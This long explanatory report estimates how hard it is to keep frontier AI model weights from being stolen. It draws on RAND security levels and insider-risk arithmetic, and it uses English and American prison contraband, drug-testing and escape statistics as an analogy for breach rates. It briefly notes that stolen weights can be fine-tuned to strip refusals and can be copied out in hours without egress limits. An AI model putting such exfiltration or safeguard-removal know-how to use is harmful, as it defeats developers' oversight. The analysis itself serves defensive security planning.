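# What prison contraband, leaked secrets and smuggled chips suggest about containing AI model weights

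## What does it mean to contain model weights, and why look at prisons?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm works through a very large collection of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Once training ends, the weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

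To contain weights is to keep every copy of them on systems the developer controls. Containment fails through exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. Containment doesn't apply to developers who publish their weights, as Moonshot AI in China does. The American research institute RAND points out in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that guarding particular copies of a published model has no value. Containment is a problem for developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) who sell access over the internet and keep the weights to themselves.

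### A file of a few terabytes

Published models give the best idea of how large these files are. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per weight. At sixteen bits per weight, a common and more precise format, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes. Its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same number of parameters.

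The leading American developers do not publish such figures. One paper estimated from outside the companies that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion. The blog post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* disputes the method. If the estimate for GPT-5.5 were right, its weights would take up roughly 5 terabytes at four bits per weight and 19 terabytes at sixteen.

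Even 19 terabytes fits on a single large hard drive. RAND counts size as an advantage for the defender, because a big file is easier to notice as it leaves. That is true if someone monitors what leaves or caps how much data can leave in a given time (an egress limit). Without either, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours.

Model weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, but less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once the model exists. The hardware needs differ too. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to train, and only a few to run. Among other things,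 a thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its units connect. RAND thinks an attacker might infer this from the weights, and regards it as harder to keep secret anyway because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. Later RAND work makes a similar point about algorithmic know-how in general, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while weights can be gathered in one place and locked up. Containing the weights therefore protects one model but does not stop a rival from learning how to build the next.

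Like any stolen file, a copy of a model's weights cannot be recalled. The original stays where it was, so nothing is missing, and the thief can easily make more copies. Barnett argues that even if every copy of a dangerous model were gone, a government might have no way of showing this to another government. The thief can also get around the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, first-named author of the RAND report, explained in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), that monitoring customers' requests doesn't help when the thief runs the model privately, and that further training can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists the same weaknesses for models that developers release on purpose.

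Nevo said that how long a theft matters depends on what one fears. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, perhaps within months, though it might still have given the thief years of advantage. If the fear is that someone will use a particular model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere doesn't remove that danger.

### Who needs access

A developer cannot simply put the weights in a vault, because every answer to a customer requires a computation over them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of work that need direct access: training, running the model, fine-tuning it (further training for a narrower purpose), and interpretability research, which examines the model's inner workings. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that in 2024 hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies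 he thought took security most seriously.

Nevo also described a hypothetical chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98% confident that any given one would not steal the weights. If the employees decide independently, the chance that none of them steals is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The 98% is Nevo's guess and has no time period attached, so the result is not a forecast. But the example correctly shows that the danger from insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it or are made to misuse it, grows with their number and can be large even when each person is unlikely to steal.

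RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about what to do. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND gets around the dispute by separating permission to use the weights from permission to read them. Most staff can work through an interface that runs approved operations without giving them the file, much as customers already do.

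### RAND's five levels

The 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. SL1 should stop the weakest class and SL5 the strongest. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
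| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
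| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the weights. RAND's SL4 covers operations that an attacker can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers those it can mount only a handful of times. Thiergart and colleagues, who are drafting a standard for SL5, compare such an operation to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly revises that judgment, concluding that proven technology is now enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models if the operator accepts fixed software, little connectivity and tight physical access. Securing training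 is harder, and the task force behind the draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Nevo noted in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that developers' published commitments stopped well short of SL5.

The scale describes attackers and security measures but gives no probability of failure. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them, but RAND puts no figure on either phrase. The closest it comes is a table in which experts scored 38 ways of attacking from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score rates one technique in one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and a technique counts as a success if it merely brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores can't be combined into a theft rate. RAND itself calls the levels a rough tool. The experts' views on the top of the scale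 ranged from SL3 measures being enough against everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state, so an average of those views is of little use to a planner.

The missing number matters because a company or government about to create a dangerous model needs to know whether its chance of losing the model is nearer 1% or 30% a year.

The developers' own history is too short to show how likely a theft is. If five companies each held valuable weights and faced a 14% risk of theft per year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all of them would go four years without a theft. A record of no known thefts is also only reliable if the companies would have noticed one.

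### Three records of strict control

Other institutions have tried for much longer to stop things from crossing a boundary, and some have counted their failures. High-security prisons try to keep phones, drugs and weapons away from prisoners, whom staff can search at any time, yet staff find these items inside every year. Governments give secrets only to people they have vetted, and some of those people leak or sell them. The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some of them there.

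Prisons are a useful comparison because control there is about as complete as it gets in peacetime. One authority owns the building, decides who enters, and has legal powers over the people inside that no technology company has over its engineers. The comparison already appears in the argument that advanced AI needs at least supermax security.

The most common mistake in reading records like these is to treat a count as a rate. Suppose ten organisations are known to have lost secrets. That is alarming if there were only 100 chances for it to happen, but much less so if there were 1,000. The number of chances is called the exposure. Its natural unit is the prisoner-year (one prisoner held for one year) for prisons, the person-year for leaks by cleared staff, and the organisation-year for the theft of a developer's weights. Ten known breaches in 1,000 organisation-years make a known rate of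 1% a year. A rate has to be given with its unit, because we can't work out a company's risk from a rate per employee without knowing how many employees have access.

The known breach rate is lower than the real one because some breaches never come to light. To estimate the real rate, we divide the known rate by the detection rate, which is the share of real breaches that become known. If a quarter of breaches become known, the 10 known ones imply about 40 real ones, and 40 in 1,000 organisation-years is 4% a year. An organisation that ran that risk for ten years would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one breach.

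This correction is the weakest part of the exercise, because nobody can observe the detection rate directly and the result depends heavily on it. The same ten breaches imply 2% a year if the detection rate is 50%, and 10% a year if it is 10%. Sometimes a second, independent count helps, as when a prison compares the drugs it seizes with the results of random drug tests. Without one, an analyst can honestly give only a range. Finds also depend on search effort, since a prison that doubles its searches will probably report more contraband even if no more is coming in.

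There is good reason to think the detection rate for attacks by states is low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced state actors had never become public. Nevo attributes the SolarWinds operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders used a software supplier's updates to reach more than 200 chosen organisations, including several US government departments. By the estimate Nevo gave, they were inside for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

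The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the new one. A frontier developer is a technology company, which suggests counting break-ins at technology companies. It also holds something that states want badly, which suggests looking at intelligence agencies. The two classes will give different rates, and no calculation can settle which is right. A narrow class, such as thefts of very large files from isolated networks, closely resembles the case but contains so few events that one more or one fewer changes the rate a great deal. A wider class contains more events, but they resemble the case less. An analyst can state the class, explain why its attackers, its controls and the thing protected are similar enough, and check how much the answer changes with a different class.

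Any resulting figure is an estimate by analogy, and the analogy can fail in either direction. It could make weights look safer than they are, because a prison that misses a phone can find it the next week, whereas a developer that loses its weights has lost them for good. Prison search teams also don't face an opponent with $1 billion to spend on one item. But the analogy could also make weights look less safe than they are. Several terabytes are harder to get through a narrow exit than a SIM card is to get past a guard, and a developer can redesign its exits in ways that a prison can't, because a prison has to let in food, lawyers and families.

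## How much contraband reaches prisoners in high-security prisons?

In the year to March 2026, staff in the prisons of England and Wales found drugs on 26,630 occasions and mobile phones on 11,916, according to the Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026). HMPPS is HM Prison and Probation Service, which is responsible for the prisons. The ministry gives no rates for finds, so the rates below were calculated by dividing the number of finds by about 87,300, the average number of prisoners over the year implied by its rates for other incidents. The rows overlap because one search can turn up several kinds of item.

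| Item | Find incidents | Per 1,000 prisoner-years |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 26,630 | 305 |
| Weapons | 13,284 | 152 |
| Mobile phones | 11,916 | 136 |
| Alcohol | 7,449 | 85 |
| SIM cards | 5,285 | 61 |
| All illicit items | 76,740 | 879 |

These rates cover prisons of every security level. They count finds rather than prisoners, so they don't mean that 30% of prisoners had drugs. One prisoner can account for several finds, and one find can be a single tablet or a parcel meant for a whole wing. The count also includes both contraband that got past the prison's defences, such as a phone in a cell, and contraband that the defences stopped, such as a packet that a body scanner picks up on a new arrival. Prisoners make some of the contraband in the table themselves, by brewing alcohol (staff found distilling equipment 541 times that year) and turning ordinary objects into weapons, so drugs and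 phones are the better measures of what gets in.

### Why more finds may not mean more contraband

The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reports in *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) that drug finds rose 25% between 2023-24 and 2024-25. It also reports that HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) accepts that finds are broadly proportionate to search activity, so the increase alone doesn't show whether more drugs came in or staff searched more.

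Seizures can rise while the share of prisoners testing positive for drugs barely changes, as happened at Manchester, a prison for men serving long sentences. Its managers paid for four extra staff to respond to drone deliveries, and seizures rose substantially. Yet 38% of prisoners tested positive in random drug tests in the year to November 2025, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Manchester* (2026), against 39% at the previous inspection in 2024. Either the extra seizures were small compared with the supply, or suppliers sent more to make up for them.

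The figures also depend on how staff record finds. In March 2022 HMPPS changed the recording form, making it easier to enter several items at once and moving "unknown" to the top of the list of drug types. "Unknown" is now the largest category of drug find, at 7,898 incidents. The ministry advises against comparing the figures directly with those from earlier years.

There is no second count of phones to compare with the number found. Staff found 15,375 phones in the 11,916 incidents, or about 176 per 1,000 prisoners. That rate is compatible with phones being either rare or common, because the number in circulation at any time also depends on how long each phone lasts before staff find it. If every phone were eventually found, after a month on average, there would be about 15 per 1,000 prisoners at any moment. If the average were a year, there would be 176. Phones that staff never find would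 raise both numbers.

### What random drug tests add

Random drug tests measure drug use in prisons without relying on searches. Every month a computer picks 5% of the prisoners in each prison that holds at least 400, and 10% in each smaller prison, and staff ask each of them for a sample. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), the national rate counts a sample containing several drugs once, excludes positives that a prescription explains, and gives results from the smaller prisons half weight because they test twice the share of their prisoners.

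In 2017-18 this method gave a positive rate of 21.3%, the last national figure that the ministry considers robust. With more than 54,000 tests that year, chance would have moved the figure by less than half a percentage point.

The rate then fell to 17.7% in 2018-19 and 14.0% in 2019-20, but HMPPS doesn't believe drug use fell with it. Two new psychoactive substances, synthetic drugs made to imitate older ones, had spread through the prisons, and the laboratory could not yet test for them. If drug use had stayed level, the tests would have been missing about a third of users by 2019-20. The laboratory can't identify a new compound beyond reasonable doubt until it obtains a reference standard, which has to be synthesised from scratch. The ministry now reviews its list of drugs twice a year and can extend it without new legislation, which shortens the delay but can't remove it.

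More recently, the problem has been patchy testing. Prisons carried out 56,679 random tests in 2025-26, more than in 2017-18, but only 82 of the roughly 121 prisons that would normally take part met their required level of testing each month. Positive rates differ so much between prisons that the ministry won't treat results from some as representative of the rest.

The missing prisons may well be worse than average. The *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) of the independent HM Inspectorate of Prisons describes two prisons, Guys Marsh and Coldingley, that restarted testing only partway through the year before their inspections. About 40% of prisoners tested positive at each. These are only two cases, but a prison without enough staff to test people may not have enough to search them either.

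Refusals can also hide drug use, because the ministry leaves them out of the calculation. In 2019-20 only 2.0% of attempted tests ended in a refusal, too few to matter much. At Swaleside, another long-term prison, the recent positive rate was 34%, but so many men refused that managers put real use closer to 50%. Even if every man who refused had taken drugs, about a quarter of those selected would have had to refuse for the managers' estimate to be right.

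Other problems push the rate up. Traces of some drugs, especially cannabis, can stay in a heavy user's body for weeks, so a prisoner may test positive for something taken before arrival. This matters most in reception prisons, which take people straight from court. A prisoner may also test positive after taking medicine that the prison pharmacy gave to someone else, which breaks the rules but doesn't involve smuggling anything into the prison.

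A positive rate also measures only the share of prisoners who took a detectable drug recently, usually within days. The share who take one at some point in a year must be at least as high and is probably much higher, since some people use drugs only occasionally. Calculating the yearly share from the positive rate would require knowing how often each prisoner uses drugs, which the random tests don't record.

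Between August 2023 and March 2025, HMPPS tested wastewater from 41 prisons for traces of drugs. Wastewater testing covers the whole prison, so nobody can refuse it, and it can detect new synthetic opioids as well as everything on the random-test list. The National Audit Office reports that the early results largely agreed with the random tests. Because the two methods are so different, the random tests are unlikely to be badly wrong overall, though they could still be wrong at a particular prison.

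Reports of prisoners who appear to be under the influence of drugs might one day provide another check. HMPPS has required prisons to submit these reports monthly since January 2025, but in some months about a third of prisons sent nothing, and some prisons reported hundreds of cases in one month and none in another.

Comparing the drug tests with the drug finds gives a rough idea of how much the finds miss. If 21% of today's prisoners would test positive at any moment, that is about 18,300 people. If a test detects use over the previous week, that implies about 950,000 person-weeks of drug use a year, against 26,630 finds, or fewer than three finds per 100 person-weeks. If it detects use over the previous month, which fits heavy cannabis use better, there are about 12 finds per 100 person-months. On either assumption, a great deal of drug use has no matching seizure, but neither figure is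 a detection rate for deliveries, because one parcel can supply many people for weeks.

### What prisoners say

The inspectorate also asks prisoners whether drugs are easy to get in their prison. In 2025-26, 41% of men said they were, up from 39% the year before and 24% in 2021-22. Inspectors visit a different set of prisons each year, so the choice of prisons could explain part of the rise.

The question measures what prisoners believe about the supply of drugs. Someone who never touches drugs may repeat what he has heard on the wing, someone who sells them has reason to play down the trade, and people differ on what "easy" means. But the question asks about supply directly, while a drug test gives only indirect evidence of it. A related question helps distinguish drug use in prison from drug use before it. In 2024-25, 11% of men said they had developed a drug or alcohol problem since arriving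 at their current prison, and they were presumably getting the drugs or alcohol inside.

In these figures, more secure prisons do not have less contraband. In category B training prisons, which hold long-term prisoners one step below the highest security category, 57% of men said drugs were easy to get. Prisoners in open prisons, which have the least physical security, were ten percentage points less likely to say so than those in training or resettlement prisons. Among the category C prisons that inspectors visited in 2025-26, Warren Hill had the lowest rate of positive drug tests, at 3%. The rate at Liverpool, a reception prison, was 46%.

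The comparison shows that demand inside a prison can outweigh differences in walls and searches. It doesn't show that security makes no difference, because the prisons also differ in whom they hold and how they treat drug use. Open prisons hold people whom the authorities trust not to walk away. Long-serving prisoners have to apply to go to Warren Hill, which has clear penalties for drug use and offers a lot to those who avoid it. Category B prisons hold men with longer to serve and, in some cases, links to organised crime.

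### Long Lartin

Long Lartin in Worcestershire provides the best evidence on high-security prisons in particular. It holds Category A men, whose escape would be highly dangerous to the public, the police or the state, as well as Category B men. A man can be in Category A without being especially likely to want drugs or a phone, and the regime exists primarily to stop him escaping.

HM Inspectorate of Prisons inspected HMP Long Lartin in the autumn of 2024. In its survey, 59% of the men who answered said it was easy to get illicit drugs and 50% said the same of alcohol, according to its *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Long Lartin* (2025). Both figures were significantly higher than at other Category A prisons. Across all the prisons inspected in 2024-25, 28% of men said alcohol was easy to get, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Health in prison*. The Inspectorate's shorter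 web summary, *HMP Long Lartin* (2025), gives a single figure of 50% for "drugs and alcohol", which understates the answer on drugs.

The test results were less extreme but still high. Over the previous year, 27.2% of random drug tests had been positive, the highest rate that any high-security prison reported. The most used drugs were cannabis and psychoactive substances, which prisoners can't get by trading ordinary prescriptions, so the supply must have come from outside. Inspectors named drones as the main route.

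Drug use before arrival can explain very little of this. When inspectors returned in 2026, an average of three prisoners a week were arriving. If the prison still held 574 men, as it did in 2024, only about 2% of them had arrived within the past month, and a high-security prison receives many of its men from other prisons.

The 27.2% rate covers all 574 men in the prison, of whom 168, or 29%, were Category A. If none of the Category A prisoners had taken drugs, a positive rate of about 38% among the rest would produce the overall figure. That is extreme but possible, since Manchester has a rate that high. The published results can therefore show how much contraband reaches the prison, but not how much reaches its most closely guarded men.

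Staff at Long Lartin also tested men they suspected of having taken drugs, and 45 of the 54 tests (83%) were positive. That rate shows that staff suspicions were usually right, but it would be a misleading estimate of how common drug use was in the prison, because only suspected users were tested.

### The 2026 return visit

By the next inspection, in February and March 2026, the positive rate had fallen to 8%. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Long Lartin* credits several measures, including wires to stop drones and firm action against corrupt staff. The fall is too large to be chance, because a prison of that size should carry out roughly 340 random tests a year, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for the earlier figure and three for the later one.

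The 19-point fall could partly reflect drugs that the random tests can't detect. Inspectors noted that the prison's separate voluntary drug tests could not detect the most commonly used psychoactive substances. If the random tests had the same gap, the true rate would be above 8%. But the national rate dropped only seven points when the tests missed new substances before the pandemic, so most of the prison's fall is probably real.

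Prisoners were still using drugs, however. Staff asked for 240 tests on suspicion during the year, and the prison carried out only 56 of them. If staff suspicions were as accurate as in 2024, the full 240 would have produced about 200 positives, some of them from the same men.

### Manchester is a weaker guide to high security

Manchester, a training prison in category B, can hold as many as 744 men serving long sentences, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Manchester* (2025). People sometimes group it with Long Lartin because inspectors raised the alarm about both at once and the same part of the prison service runs them. In January 2026 Manchester held about 550 men, including some category A prisoners on one wing. Its 38% positive rate was among the highest of all prisons, but that is much better evidence about a struggling category B prison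 than about high-security prisons.

The inspectorate called the prison's state "appalling" in 2024 and "precarious" in 2026. The prison was short of 30% of its officers, often moved staff from testing to other work, and had replaced only a handful of the insecure windows that drones were using. Its record shows how controls perform when an institution can't staff or repair them, so it is a poor estimate of how they perform when they work as intended.

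Surveys and drug tests can rank prisons differently. Half of Manchester's prisoners said in 2026 that drugs were easy to get, compared with 59% at Long Lartin in 2024, but Manchester's positive test rate was 11 percentage points higher. The tests deserve more weight in an estimate of how many prisoners contraband reaches, because prisoners have to take a drug to test positive for it.

### What range of rates is left?

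Long Lartin's positive drug-test rates were 27% in the worse year and 8% in the better one. If the tests miss one user in three, as they may have done nationally in 2019-20, the real figures are about 41% and 12%. If they miss nobody, and every man who arrived in the past month tested positive because of drugs taken before he came, the lower figure drops to about 6%. So roughly 6% to 41% of the men had recently taken smuggled drugs, depending on the year and on how good the tests were. Even in the better year, the share was well above 1%.

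Much less is known about phones. Across all prisons, staff find phones about 136 times per 1,000 prisoner-years. This shows that phones get in regularly, but without an independent count, nobody can say what share staff find. The national figures also don't separate out high-security prisons.

These figures don't measure how often smuggling attempts succeed. That would require counting the parcels that got through unseen as well as those that staff intercepted. A prison where 8% of men test positive might be stopping nine deliveries in ten or one in ten, depending on how many people are trying and how much each delivery contains.

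The rate per prison is easier to state but almost uninformative, because small risks add up across prisoners as they did across the 50 employees in Nevo's example. If each of 574 prisoners had an independent 1% chance of receiving something illicit in a year, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 99.7%. At the levels of drug use found in the tests, at least one is certain to succeed. The rate per prison-year would therefore be 100% for Long Lartin in both 2024 and 2026, even though the share of men testing positive fell by more than two-thirds in between.

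## Which prison controls work, and why do so few high-security prisoners escape?

Drug use at Long Lartin fell after the prison installed anti-drone wires and acted against corrupt staff. Inspectors could not compare it with a similar prison that lacked those measures, and most evidence on prison controls has the same weakness. The best-designed study, from California, found a smaller gain.

### How contraband gets in

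Most contraband comes in with staff, with visitors, in the post or by drone. New prisoners also carry some in, and people throw packages over the walls. The National Audit Office reports that HMPPS can't reliably measure how much arrives by each route, though HMPPS thinks the main weaknesses are poor searches of post, prisoners, visitors and staff.

The controls on every route have gaps. HMPPS vets new staff, but they can become corrupt years later. It received a record 113,000 intelligence reports about staff corruption in 2024, while its Counter Corruption Unit opened only 79 cases in the first three months of 2025. Dogs help search visitors, but prisons in a region share them. Many prisons are too short of staff to photocopy all letters, and the law restricts opening mail from lawyers and courts. Flying a drone within 400 metres of a prison is illegal, but at many prisons the windows and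 netting don't keep drone deliveries out. Staff reported 43% more drone sightings in 2024-25 than the year before, though better reporting may explain some of the increase.

When one route closes, suppliers may switch to another, which criminologists call displacement. If searches at the gate find less contraband, that could mean that less is getting in or that more is coming over the wall. To tell which, an evaluation has to measure drugs or phones across the whole prison.

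### When visits stopped

In March 2020 the Texas prison system limited prisoners' post to plain white paper and a few photographs. Two weeks later it stopped all visits because of COVID-19. Staff still found drugs in common areas 2,297 times in 2020, against 2,301 in 2019, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas prisons stopped in-person visits and limited mail. Drugs got in anyway* (2021). The number of prisoners fell by about 16%, so finds per prisoner rose by as much as 19%. If families had been the main suppliers and nobody had replaced them, finds should have fallen sharply.

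This before-and-after comparison had no other prison system as a control, and another smuggling route opened the same year. Officers largely stopped searching one another at the front gate, partly to avoid infection and partly because they were short-handed. More than a dozen people who had lived or worked in the prisons told reporters that staff were the main source of drugs. After a search of one entire prison, the agency removed 15 employees. Officials said fewer prisoners were failing random drug tests but gave no figures. Those figures would be better evidence than the amount of drugs found.

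The Texas figures show that a prison drug market can survive without visits. They don't show that visitors had brought in few drugs before, because suppliers may have started using staff instead. Confirmed drug-related deaths in Texas prisons and state jails rose from 4 in 2020 to at least 131 in 2025, according to the newspaper San Antonio Current, though the rise could reflect stronger drugs as well as a larger supply.

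Evidence from Quebec points the other way. *Factors associated with changes in illicit opioid use during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Park, Linthwaite and colleagues, 2022) surveyed men in three provincial prisons. Of 123 who had recently used illicit opioids, 72 (59%) said they were using less than before March 2020, and 24 said they were using more. But the question also covered drug use outside prison, and only 35% of the men had spent more than half of the period inside. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what was getting into the prisons.

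### Scanning the post

Several American states now give prisoners copies of their letters instead of the originals, to keep out paper soaked in drugs. Pennsylvania made this change in September 2018. Drug finds fell from 5.9 per 1,000 prisoners in August to 3.4 in December, according to the magazine Governing, but the state also installed drone detectors and began inspecting books at a separate centre.

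Pennsylvania's drug tests are less encouraging. About 0.7% of random tests were positive for most of 2018, but the rate rose to 1.0% in August. It dropped after the change but was back to 0.9% by December. The state acted partly because August was unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. By December 2022 the rate was 2.7%, according to Prison Legal News' *Five Years After Limiting Personal Visits and Banning Mail, Drug Use Worse*. Much else can change in four years, so this doesn't show that scanning made things worse, but any benefit was too small to stop the rise.

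Results elsewhere conflict. North Carolina officials said that a trial in four women's prisons had halved contraband, according to WAMC's *Mail to anyone in North Carolina prisons will now be scanned* (2021). In New Mexico, the rate of positive tests nearly doubled in the year after scanning began, according to *Mail Scanning*, a page by the campaign group Restore Justice. None of these figures has a comparison group. Sanders's *Mail scanning isn't the solution to drug use in prisons* (2026) points out that Illinois made scanning permanent in January 2026 even though its prison department admitted having no evidence that it would keep drugs out.

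### Scanners at the gate

In 2019 the British government announced a £100 million Security Investment Programme for prisons in England and Wales. *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study* (Ramzan, Harries and colleagues, 2024) evaluated most of it. The programme put 75 X-ray body scanners into 74 prisons. By March 2024 staff had carried out almost 520,000 scans, and about 53,000 of them, or one in ten, appeared to show a hidden object. The scanners may have stopped fewer than 53,000 deliveries, because some results were false alarms and staff may have scanned the same person several times. The share of all new arrivals carrying something may also differ from one in ten, because staff may scan only prisoners they have reason to suspect.

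The scanners probably did stop some smuggling. HMPPS intelligence analysts noticed more phones in prisoners' incoming property, which could mean people had stopped hiding them in their bodies. Staff also reported more drones and more packages thrown over walls. But the pandemic had cut the number of people coming through the gates, and Ramzan and colleagues thought this had probably reduced smuggling there more than the new equipment had. They couldn't separate the two effects because the programme covered all closed men's prisons, leaving none for comparison. Most of their evidence came from interviews and focus groups with 183 people in 12 prisons. An Australian study by Corrective Services NSW concluded only that body scanners had the potential to detect contraband effectively.

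The British programme also aimed to stop mobile phones from working inside prisons. Blocking is attractive because a phone that can't connect is of little use, even if staff never find it. HMPPS spent £18.6 million on phone detection and blocking. The evaluation covered five outcomes, but whether phones had stopped working wasn't one of them, so it can't show whether blocking succeeded.

California tested much stricter searches at one prison in Corcoran. From November 2018, staff had to screen every package and every person entering, including their colleagues, day and night. Clement, Kieckhaefer and Marshall (2021), in *Contraband Interdiction Pilot Program (CIPP), Full Evaluation Report*, compared the results with earlier years and, on some measures, with a second prison. Most of what the entrance scanners found was in people's belongings. But staff still found contraband most often in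 the housing units, so the entrance screening was not stopping all of it.

Clement and colleagues concluded that the pilot helped. Prisoners committed fewer drug possession offences in 2019 and 2020. But disciplinary cases for positive drug tests had already fallen in 2018, when the pilot ran for only two months, and they rose again in 2020. The prison was also treating addiction with medication, which could have reduced demand. So the pilot is poor evidence of what searching staff achieves by itself.

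### What California's earlier crackdown achieved

In the 2014-15 financial year, California began a drug crackdown at 11 prisons, using dogs, drug-trace detectors and some full-body scans. Three prisons had an intensive version and eight a moderate one. In the first results, the share of tested prisoners found to be using drugs rose from 5.5% to 7.3% in a year at eight of the 11 prisons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug use appears to rise in California prisons even after crackdown*. A fuller version of the same story on the website Corrections1 reported a jump at the three intensive prisons.

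However, a later evaluation, *California's Enhanced Drug and Contraband Interdiction Program* (Raphael, Lofstrom and Martin, 2017), found that the intensive version of the programme cut failed drug tests by 23%, while the moderate version had no discernible effect. It compared the 11 prisons with others that had had similar rates of failed tests before the crackdown, and counted refusals as failures so that prisoners could not improve the figures by refusing. Drug use can rise even while a programme is working, if it would have risen further without it. The early figures could not show this because they had no comparison group, and they covered only the first year.

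The two versions differed mainly in how much scanning staff did, which suggests that a little extra searching may achieve nothing. Phone seizures also fell by 13% at the intensive prisons, CBS News reported. Recorded drug offences rose there, possibly because staff were searching harder.

Drug tests detect drugs from any source, so the 23% reduction already accounts for suppliers switching routes. Drug use does seem to have fallen at the intensive prisons, but more than three-quarters of the expected test failures still happened. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only three of these prisons, and the state chose them for their serious contraband problems rather than at random.

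### England's 10 Prisons Project

A British project in 2018 appeared to do much better. The government spent £10 million on ten struggling prisons to reduce drug supply, improve living conditions and strengthen leadership. Positive random drug tests fell from 26.6% in August 2018 to 13.4% in March 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Results from the 10 Prisons Project* (2019). The assault rate fell by 16%, compared with 8% nationally.

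Some of the fall in positive tests may not have been real, because the tests missed new synthetic drugs in those years. The national positive rate fell by about a sixth between 2017-18 and 2018-19. The same proportional fall would have taken the ten prisons from 26.6% to about 22%, so most of their improvement would remain. But the government picked these prisons because they were doing badly, and the before and after figures each cover a single month. Positive tests rose at two of the ten, Leeds and Nottingham, according to The Independent's *Rise in violence in three of 10 troubled jails*. The project also changed so many things at once that its results can't show how much of the improvement came from better searching.

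### Unspent budgets and broken scanners

Prisons don't always use the security equipment they have. When HMPPS asked prisons how often they used their new gate security, some said all the time and others said never. The programme had paid for extra staff to run it, but managers could move them to other work, and often did. The support staff who typically run prison gates were also becoming less experienced. By March 2023, 42% of them had been in the job less than two years, up from 27% three years earlier.

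The National Audit Office found that HMPPS had spent only £75 million of the programme's £100 million. Gate security had the biggest shortfall, partly because HMPPS failed to buy baggage scanners in time. Counter-corruption work and training received less than half of their budget. HMPPS said it had spent the remaining money on other operational costs. It later spent only 53% of a revised £20.5 million budget for security under the government's drug strategy.

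One prison couldn't X-ray prisoners' luggage for many months because nobody had repaired the machine. Internal auditors found that 40% of the prisons they sampled lacked complete and accurate training records for equipment such as body scanners. About a third couldn't show that they had checked the quality of their searches. Operators may have been trained without a record being kept, but some staff told researchers they had learned to use the equipment from colleagues by word of mouth.

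Repairs can be slow. HMPPS approved money for secure windows and netting at Manchester prison in 2021, but in 2025 it told the National Audit Office that it expected the work to take another seven years. The building is listed, which limits changes to its exterior.

The weak results may come partly from scanners that stood unused or broken, which makes it hard to know how well the controls could work. But an organisation that adopts similar controls can expect some of them to fail in the same ways, so its estimates should allow for poor upkeep.

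### Escapes from the same prisons

Prisoners rarely escape from the same prison system. According to the Ministry of Justice, nobody escaped from inside a prison in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, and there have been no more than four such escapes in any year since 2004-05. Fourteen prisoners escaped while under escort, for example on the way to court or hospital, 11 of them from escorts run by private contractors and three from escorts run by HMPPS.

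| How the prisoner got out | Number in 2025-26 | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from inside a prison | 0 | About 87,300 prisoner-years | None |
| Escape from a contractor's escort | 11 | 589,420 journeys | 1 in 54,000 |
| Failure to return from temporary release | 51 | 404,005 releases | 1 in 7,900 |
| Release by mistake | 192 | About 87,300 prisoner-years | 1 in 450 |

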